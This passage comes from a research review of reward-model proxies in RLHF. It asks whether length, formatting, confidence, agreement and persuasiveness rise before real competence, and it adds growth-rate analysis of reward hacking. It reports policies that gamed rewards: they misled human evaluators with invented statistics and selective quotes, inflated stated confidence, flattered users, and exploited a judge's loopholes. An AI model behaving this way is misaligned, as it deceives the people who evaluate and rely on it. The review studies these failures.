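Singhal and colleagues' analysis of confidence averages over four later epochs, so it shows which pairs were easy for the models but not which they learned first. The analysis leaves out the first epoch because it was noisy, but WorldPM's results suggest that a reward model learns to use length very early.

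The balanced data was made by removing pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost, whatever the difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length but left the reward model barely better than chance, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the model's reliance on length, because balancing also shrank the training set and length was still a useful clue on the test data. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but the model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly, so it had learned other features. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

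### Is length simple or just common?

WorldPM may have learned to use length early because length is simple. But preferring the longer answer is also right for most of the pairs, which may be why the model learned it first. Wang and colleagues give both explanations. They cite earlier work in which weak or undertrained models favour obvious surface features. They also describe the model as fitting the majority of pairs first, until fitting the rest requires features that work for both groups.

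If the majority explanation is right, a developer could forecast the order in which a reward model learns features just by counting how often each one wins in the preference data. Such counts are necessary to predict the direction of a preference. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless. The longer answer wins in about 60% of the pairs in the training set that *RRM* (2024) examines, but in only 31.5% of those in POVID, a dataset of answers about images, according to *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Long and short answers are equally easy to detect, so simplicity might predict that length will matter early, but not whether the model will prefer longer or shorter answers.

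The majority pattern is not a complete explanation either. The trained WorldPM models ranked many more pairs correctly than they could have by length alone, so judging answers by content fits a larger majority of pairs than judging by length, yet the models took longer to learn it. Length can't have slowed that learning much, because under Qiu and colleagues' formula, such a weak proxy hardly reduces the target's gradient.

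But quality is made up of many features, such as whether an answer contains a factual error or skips a step. Almost any two answers differ in length, while each of these features probably differs in fewer pairs and is probably harder to detect. A version of the majority explanation that counts how often each feature distinguishes the answers could therefore still be right.

The RLCD result seems to count against the idea that reward models learn length by fitting the majority of comparisons. If the longer answer wins only half the time, fitting the majority gives no reason to prefer it, but the reward still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. However, the model may have been rewarding something that tends to make answers longer, such as detail. The correlation alone can't distinguish this from a preference for length itself.

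Singhal and colleagues also added pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to a different one. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly raised accuracy. The extra pairs may have given the model another easy feature to learn, relevance. But they probably also made longer answers win slightly less often, because the winners were previously rejected answers and the losers were previously preferred ones.

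In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) based a method on the assumption that length is a simple feature. They trained a large reward model together with a small one, which had a higher learning rate and received noisy inputs. The small model was meant to learn the preference for length so that the large one could learn what people actually wanted. They report that this improved the policy's answers. But a small model would also learn length if it merely fitted the majority of the training examples, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

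#### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A clean test needs two features that differ between the responses in every pair and agree with the label equally often, say 60% of the time, independently of each other. One must be simple and the other complex, by a measure such as description length taken before training. Researchers would then track how much the reward model relies on each feature at successive checkpoints. The model should learn the simple feature first if simplicity determines the order, and both at the same time if only the rate of agreement with the label matters. Raising the complex feature's agreement to 65% would sharpen the test, because the two explanations would then predict opposite orders.

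Some natural data could help with this. Wang and colleagues found that in one coding test, Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers were mostly shorter than its incorrect ones, with a $\phi$ of about −0.6 between correctness and length. They excluded these answers from their evaluation as biased. Measuring accuracy on such pairs at each checkpoint would show how far into training a reward model keeps choosing longer, wrong answers.

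Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest existing experiment in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every pair with bold text or every pair with lists from a preference dataset, then added back a small number in which the answer with the format always beat the same answer without it. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on this data and tested them on 200 pairs of answers per format, identical apart from the formatting.

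| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference, so a proxy feature doesn't need to fit most of the dataset. It may be enough for the answer with the feature to be preferred in most of the pairs where the feature appears, and here it was preferred in all of them. This risk would therefore show up in a count over the pairs whose answers differ in format, but not in a count over the whole dataset.

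The added pairs for bold and for lists were equally common and equally predictive, so under the majority explanation the reward model should have favored both formats equally. But lists had more effect in small amounts, and bold had more effect at 0.70%. Zhang and colleagues also remark that bold tended to dominate when they added both in equal proportions. Some difference between the features evidently matters, but it may not be simplicity. The reward model already slightly favored bold before any biased pairs were added, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how easily it could detect either format. They also tested only finished models, so the order of learning is unknown.

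Li and colleagues came closer to varying difficulty directly. They trained reward models to score answers about images, and found that text-only versions were on average just 1.2 percentage points less accurate. Removing length differences from the test data lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so these models must have found subtler patterns in the text. The models trained with images had learned such patterns too. On data from other sources, their accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on answer pairs where a text-only model failed than on pairs where it succeeded.

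Li and colleagues attribute this to text being easier to learn from than images. They tested the idea by varying how many patches the model divides an image into, as a rough measure of how hard visual features are to learn. The number of patches correlated with how well the reward models generalised, although adding more eventually stopped helping. The labels stayed the same, so label counts could not explain this difference. The result supports the idea that ease of learning plays a role, but it too comes from models that had finished training.

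### Do tone, confidence and agreement follow the same course?

WorldPM's measurements over training cover only length and Markdown. For other proxy features, the evidence comes mostly from finished reward models.

One example is an affirmative tone, which Zhang and colleagues found in 5.6% of the preferred answers and 5.2% of the rejected ones in a large collection of preference data. FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, chose the affirmative version of an answer 59.5% of the time. In UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, the tone was slightly more common in rejected answers (11.7%) than in preferred ones (10.9%). Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, chose the affirmative version 21% of the time. Each model's preference was in the same direction as the difference in its training data, but much stronger. But these are only two models, and they differ in many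 other ways.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible, then compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

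How often the reward models disagreed with people doesn't simply follow how easy each feature is to detect. Lists are easier to detect than vagueness, because a program can recognise a list from its formatting but needs some understanding of an answer to recognise that it is vague. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, and on only about 15% for lists. The rate for lists is low partly because people like them too. When only one of the two answers in the training data had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

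Counting the training data would not have given much warning about jargon either. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which is close to even. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn small imbalances like this into strong preferences. As with the ideal judge, we should expect some strengthening when a model has to choose one answer or the other, but that doesn't explain why it would choose jargon when people clearly preferred the plain version.

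People chose the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

Agreement with the user predicts human choices in some datasets. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic data, which found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted the preferred answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a particular bias in labellers' choices predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. This is close to the majority explanation because the result depends on the labellers' choices, not on how easily a network can detect agreement.

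Simplicity bias predicts that a reward model should learn to reward length before agreement with the user, unless pre-training has already made agreement easy to recognise. The model can estimate length from the answer alone, but detecting agreement requires inferring what the user believes and comparing the answer with it. None of these studies tested this prediction by measuring both features in a reward model during training.

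*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages, but in the language models that write the answers rather than in reward models. In two open model families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase on one test occurred before preference training. This suggests that a reward model built from such a language model may start with some representation of agreement, but it doesn't show when the reward model learns to reward it.

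The evidence on confident wording also comes from a policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with a reward model and found that its expressed confidence rose only when they added a penalty for length, and otherwise stayed at its starting level. This is consistent with a reward model that gives some reward for confidence, which the policy exploits once longer answers no longer increase its reward. But they measured confidence in the policy's answers, so the result doesn't show when the reward model acquired such a preference.

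## Do length, tone and confidence rise before competence in RLHF?

Reward models seem to learn to use length early, but a policy trained on their scores need not change in the same order. Most studies of RLHF compare models only before and after training, which doesn't show which changes came first. If a model's answers end up longer but no more accurate, the model may have learned length first, become more accurate early and then lost the gain, or had little accuracy left to gain.

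### Length in PPO training

Singhal and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B policies with PPO, usually for 150 to 200 steps, and asked how much of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers. They sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. If $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, counting both models, and $\bar{R}_b$ is the average reward there, the non-length gain is

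$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{\sum_{b'} n_{b'}} \left(\bar{R}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{R}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right).$$

Suppose short answers get a reward of 0 and long ones get 1. Before training, 80% of the answers are short. Afterwards only 20% are, and answers of either length get 0.1 more than before. The average reward has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but only 0.1 of that increase, or 14%, comes from something other than the shift to longer answers.

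| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The last row shows the results of repeating the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. Singhal and colleagues ran this check because the answers before and after training on WebGPT and Stack hardly overlapped in length, which left few buckets to compare. The share for Stack is probably high because its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

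The non-length gain comes from the reward model's scores, so it includes any gain from tone or formatting and isn't a measure of competence. The method can also count the extra reward for a correct explanation as a gain from length if the explanation makes the answer longer.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

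The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models, meant to imitate human annotators, then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often each policy won, with the average length of its answers in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
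| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward did almost no better than the formula. Any preference the judges may have for long answers can't explain the whole result, because on WebGPT the policy trained only for length wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and still won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

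In these experiments, length accounts for much of what PPO achieved on two of the three datasets. The analysis compares only the starting model with the finished one, so it can't show whether length rose before competence.

### Length during DPO training

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and tested it at intermediate checkpoints. The training data were conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless reply. The preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 75.7.

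Within the first 10% of an epoch, the policy's answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's. The policy's win rate against the preferred replies, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept moving away from the starting model, but the win rate didn't improve.

Length and win rate rose within the same short period, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, so the early gain in win rate may reflect length rather than quality.

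In a second run, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO objective, and the answers hardly grew longer. The win rate rose steadily throughout training and ended higher than in the ordinary run, with answers about half as long. Since length barely changed, GPT-4's bias toward long answers can't account for this rise. Improvements other than length seem to take most of two epochs, whereas answers in the ordinary run doubled in length within a small part of one.

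Park and colleagues hypothesize the same explanation, that ordinary DPO quickly exploits length and fails to learn more complex features of good answers. But the evidence that quality is learned slowly comes from a run with a length penalty added to the objective. The penalty gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won, so it may have changed how fast the policy learned other things. In the ordinary run, quality might have improved early and then stalled.

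This preference for length would have been hard to detect from the training data, because the reward implied by the policy's probabilities had little or no correlation with length on the human-labelled replies. But length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on replies the policy wrote itself.

#### Gains that disappear later in training

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) followed a larger set of runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and saved four intermediate checkpoints in a single epoch. GPT-4 again judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

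With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs had their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Across runs, the win rate roughly followed a curve that earlier work had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. It rises until $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls.

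The policy improves first and deteriorates later, which appears to be the opposite of the order that simplicity bias predicts. But part of the early improvement may again be due to GPT-4's bias towards longer answers. The later decline is harder to explain that way, because a judge with that bias should not give a policy lower scores for writing more. Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty did not prevent the decline either, so the policies must have been getting worse in other ways.

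Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well length alone predicted the implied reward of each policy's answers. Length explained much more of the reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and it explained more when the policy had stayed close to its starting model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to its starting model. This fits the idea that policies learn length first, because every policy is close to its starting model early in training. However, the tightly constrained runs stayed close throughout training, so the result is only indirect evidence about the order of learning.

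### Lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues studied two proxy features, bold text and lists. Their starting policy, a Llama-3-8B model after supervised fine-tuning, used lists in 27% of its answers and bold in 0.4%. They trained it with a deliberately biased reward model, which chose the bold version of an answer 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time.

They compared PPO with two forms of DPO. In the offline form, the starting model writes all the training answers. In the iterative form, the current policy writes new answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model labels them. The table also includes two models from other groups, whose reward models had no injected bias. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2 and is corrected for length. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

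| | Bold | Lists | Win rate | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Iterative DPO, other group | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% | 64.0% |
| PPO, other group | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

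Formatting increased a lot in every case, including with reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. Scores on mathematics and programming changed by only a few points, and some fell. But the training prompts came from a general collection of requests, so there was little reason to expect large gains on these tests.

The iterative runs give some evidence about which rises first. Zhang and colleagues report that after the first round, the policy was about as biased towards bold and lists as the offline DPO policy. The win rate had by then risen from 10.2% to 20.7%, which was 46% of its eventual increase. If the rates in the table are a fair guide, lists had made about 62% of their eventual increase and bold only about 14%, so lists rose earlier than the win rate and bold rose later.

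Bold and lists are both easy to detect and write, and the reward model favoured them about equally often. The clearest difference is that lists were already common and bold was rare. This supports the simpler forecast, which counts how often the starting model already uses each format, though the reward model may also have given lists a larger bonus. Win rate is also a poor measure of competence here, because GPT-4 strongly favours both formats.

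Zhang and colleagues tested for a preference for emojis and an affirmative tone only in the models that judge answers. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis 87% of the time, while the reward model FsfairX chose it 15% of the time. Their experiments do not show whether a policy would learn either feature before it became more competent.

### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They also attached random ratings to existing answers and found that reward models consistently gave higher scores to answers with high ratings, whether or not the answers were good. A policy could therefore increase its reward by stating a higher rating, without improving its answers.

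They measured overconfidence by expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. In at least two cases, overconfidence shrank as competence improved. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, calibration error fell from 0.208 to 0.173 and accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% when the model answered directly. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257 and accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%.

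One reason is that the starting model was already so confident that its confidence had almost no room to rise. If stated confidence is above accuracy in every group, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On GSM8K with direct answers, that gives an average confidence of about 98% before PPO and 99% after it, although the model answered only 12% and 11% of the questions correctly.

Ordinary PPO also gave the policy little opportunity to learn this hack, because the training prompts did not ask for a confidence rating. When Leng and colleagues added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, confidence rose much more. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, average confidence was at most 87% in the starting model and about 99% after training, while accuracy rose only from 41% to 44%.

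In this version of the experiment, the policy exploited confidence more than it improved at the task. But the measurements come from before and after training, so they can't show whether confidence rose first. A numerical rating is also a narrow measure of confidence, because a policy could learn to write high ratings without sounding more confident in its answers.

### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the proxy was whether an answer convinces people. One policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general human preferences. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark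 and 0 otherwise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, an average of 34.

People then judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer was produced before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
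|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but the policies became better at making wrong answers look right. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test that the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

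When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a policy for actual correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the policies could have improved at the task, but the flawed reward prevented it.

Simplicity bias does not easily explain persuasiveness. The trained policies invented statistics, chose misleading quotations and kept their arguments consistent, which is much more complex than writing a longer answer. Persuading someone may still be easier for a 7-billion-parameter model than finding the right answer in a long passage, but Wen and colleagues did not measure the difficulty of either in advance. They also measured approval and correctness only at the start and end of training, so correctness could have risen and then fallen, as the win rate did in many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

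### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Suggesting an incorrect answer reduced LLaMA 2's accuracy by up to 27%. These were finished assistants, so the results don't show when in training the sycophancy arose.

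The researchers then optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, both with reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. As they optimised more strongly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so the general claim that agreement rises early is too broad. They suggest that agreement is only one of several features the reward model favours.

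*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that training before the preference stage matters too. The table shows two of its tests on three open models. One measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, and the other measures how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

| | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
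| Sides with the user: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with the user: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with the user: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Abandons a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

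Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, which became 11.7 points more likely to side with the user during a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Most of the change in that model happened outside preference training.

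These comparisons are more detailed than a single before-and-after measurement, but each stage contains many training steps. They also use DPO or a similar method for preference training, so they do not directly test PPO with a separate reward model.

### Is length a proxy or a part of quality?

An early rise in length may be an early rise in competence if longer answers are better because they explain more. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal. One of their WebGPT examples asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before training, the policy answered paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly answered iron nails and aluminium nails, but added more than a hundred words of explanation, much of it unnecessary and some of it confused.

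Other results show that policies can improve without getting longer. When Singhal and colleagues trained on Stack with a reward model trained on length-balanced data, answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. Park and colleagues compared DPO runs with answers of similar length. On the conversation data, runs with a length penalty but more freedom to change in other ways had win rates nearly 20% higher.

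So length was not necessary for these gains, though some of the extra length in ordinary training may have been useful. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the sentences added at each checkpoint are correct and relevant. A win rate that corrects for length is not enough, since it also removes credit for useful explanations.

### Which baseline?

A pre-trained model may already be competent before RLHF begins, so saying that length rises before competence makes little sense unless "competence" means improvement over the starting model. The measured starting level also depends on how the model is tested. Before any reinforcement learning, Leng and colleagues' Llama3-8B model answered 12% of GSM8K questions correctly when it had to answer directly and 55% when it could reason first. A policy that only learns to write out its reasoning could therefore seem to gain an ability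 it already had, while its answers get longer.

A fair comparison also needs a common scale for tokens and percentages. If $m_f(t)$ is the level of feature $f$ at step $t$, one option is to measure progress as

$$p_f(t) = \frac{m_f(t) - m_f(0)}{m_f^{*} - m_f(0)},$$

where $m_f^{*}$ is the level that the same model reaches when the reward depends only on that feature. Suppose a policy starts with 100-token answers and 70% accuracy, and that separate runs rewarded for length and for correctness reach 200 tokens and 80%. A checkpoint with 150-token answers and 72% accuracy has made half of the possible progress on length and a fifth of it on accuracy.

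Dividing by the change within the same run would not work for Wen and colleagues' policies, because their correctness ended about where it started. The change in their control run, which was rewarded for true correctness, can be used instead. Singhal and colleagues' length-only runs could provide the same comparison for length, although their formula sets a target length in advance. Neither study applied such a scale to successive checkpoints.

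By this standard, the evidence that proxies rise before competence is thin. Park and colleagues found that length rose very early, but the claim that quality rises later rests on a separate run with a length penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lists increased before the win rate did, but bold text did not. Confidence and persuasiveness were measured only at endpoints, and much of the agreement with users was present before preference training. Both studies that followed DPO through training measured quality by GPT-4's choices, so they can't show when the policies became more likely to answer correctly.

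## Why does reinforcement learning exploit some rewarded behaviours sooner than others?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy already does, which may be why lists spread earlier than bold text in Zhang and colleagues' runs. A short calculation gives the expected effect of a difference in base rate, which depends heavily on how the training method scales its updates.

### How a rare behaviour grows

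Suppose a share $p$ of a policy's answers show some behaviour, and each of these answers earns a bonus $b$. Let $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model and $\theta$ is the log-odds of the behaviour. If nothing else affects the reward, the average reward is $bp$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d(bp)}{d\theta} = b\,p(1-p).$$

Plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes $\theta$ in proportion to this slope. With learning rate $\eta$,

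$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta b\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \eta b\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

A low base rate slows growth twice. Few answers earn the bonus, so the log-odds rise slowly, and a given rise in the log-odds adds little to a small probability. While $p$ is small, $dp/dt$ is about $\eta b p^2$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p} = \eta b t,$$

where $p_0$ is the base rate. The behaviour therefore takes off after about $1/(\eta b p_0)$ steps, and one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

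GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only this behaviour varies between answers, the standard deviation in a large group is $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

and the wait is about $2/(\eta\sqrt{p_0})$. A behaviour that is ten times rarer now takes only about three times as long. The size of the bonus has cancelled out, so a tiny bonus works as fast as a large one as long as nothing else affects the reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general version. When rewards are 0 or 1, the update on a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation, or to the variance if training skips the division.

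Third, the log-odds might rise by a constant amount $c$ per step. This would happen if each step moved the policy to the best policy under a KL penalty measured from the previous step, because that adds $b/\beta$ to the log-odds every time. The Adam optimiser can have a similar effect because it rescales updates by their recent size. The wait is then about $\ln(1/p_0)/c$, so a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes only about $\ln(10)/c$ more steps.

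| Growth of the log-odds | Wait is roughly proportional to | Wait from 0.01%, compared with 1% | Share of the wait from 1% spent reaching 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $p(1-p)$ | $1/p_0$ | 93 times as long | 48% |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ | 10 times as long | 30% |
| Constant | $\ln(1/p_0)$ | 2 times as long | 15% |

The last two columns use the exact solutions, and the wait ends when half of the answers show the behaviour. Under the first rule, the behaviour takes almost half of the wait to double in frequency, so a developer watching the overall rate would notice very little during that time.

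When training includes a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference model, a behaviour's base rate also affects how often it occurs at the end of training, as the first section showed for the best possible policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a similar dependence for GRPO, where the probability of earning the reward follows a recursion that includes the reference model's probability of earning it.

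### Hidden words

The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) come close to the simple case in which only one behaviour matters. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward if a story contained a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, and onset was the step at which half of the stories contained the word. The last three columns of the table show the onsets each rule predicts when fitted to the result for "forgotten".

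| Hidden word | Base rate | Observed onset | $1/p_0$ | $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ | $\ln(1/p_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 62 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 431 | 88 | 29 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. A sixth word, "whisper", was in 83.59% of the stories from the start.

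None of the three rules fits all five words. The $1/p_0$ rule rises far too fast as $p_0$ falls. The logarithmic rule is right for "midnight" but predicts that the rarer words take off much too early, and the square-root rule comes closest for those. Prime Intellect describes two regimes: above a base rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps, and below it, a slow search for the first rewarded examples takes up most of the time.

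The base rates of the rare words are probably very uncertain. All six percentages match whole counts out of 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If that was the sample size, which is only inferred from the figures, "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. One appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so even the order of the three rarest words is unclear. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the failure of the $1/p_0$ rule, though, because the sample would have to understate the rates of several words at once.

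Some rare words also require larger changes to the story. Training for "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model had apparently moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. "Copper" caused almost no shift, because a forest story can easily include a copper key. "Tuesday" may therefore have been slow for a reason that neither its base rate nor a calculation with a single $\theta$ can capture.

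In later runs that rewarded "silver", the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of onset, the point where half of the answers contained the word. Prime Intellect treats this as evidence about the mechanism, but the peak follows from the definition of onset, because the variance of any yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 50%. The peak also comes too late to serve as a warning.

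### Small groups bring back the slow rule

The square-root rule assumes that each group contains several answers with the behaviour. If $p$ is much smaller than $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, most groups contain none and nearly all the rest contain one. A group with one such answer occurs with a probability of about $Gp$, and by Bay and Yearick's formula it produces an update proportional to $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The average update is therefore proportional to

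$$Gp \times \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\sqrt{G-1}.$$

This depends on $p$ rather than $\sqrt{p}$, so the wait again grows as $1/p_0$. Larger groups shorten the wait, which agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start earlier. The correction matters even for fairly common behaviours. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a base rate of 5%, groups of eight produce only 54% of the update that the square-root rule implies.

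Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this with small groups in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The untrained policy wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data in which 14 such patterns each made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

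They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded answers it should produce per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step,

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p_0 \times a,$$

where $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of test answers, counting only wrong answers that the judge accepted, had risen by 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

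The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure in that run. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six of these runs, and the base rate alone in two. The onset was also almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales. This is the $1/p_0$ rule, which did not hold for the hidden words.

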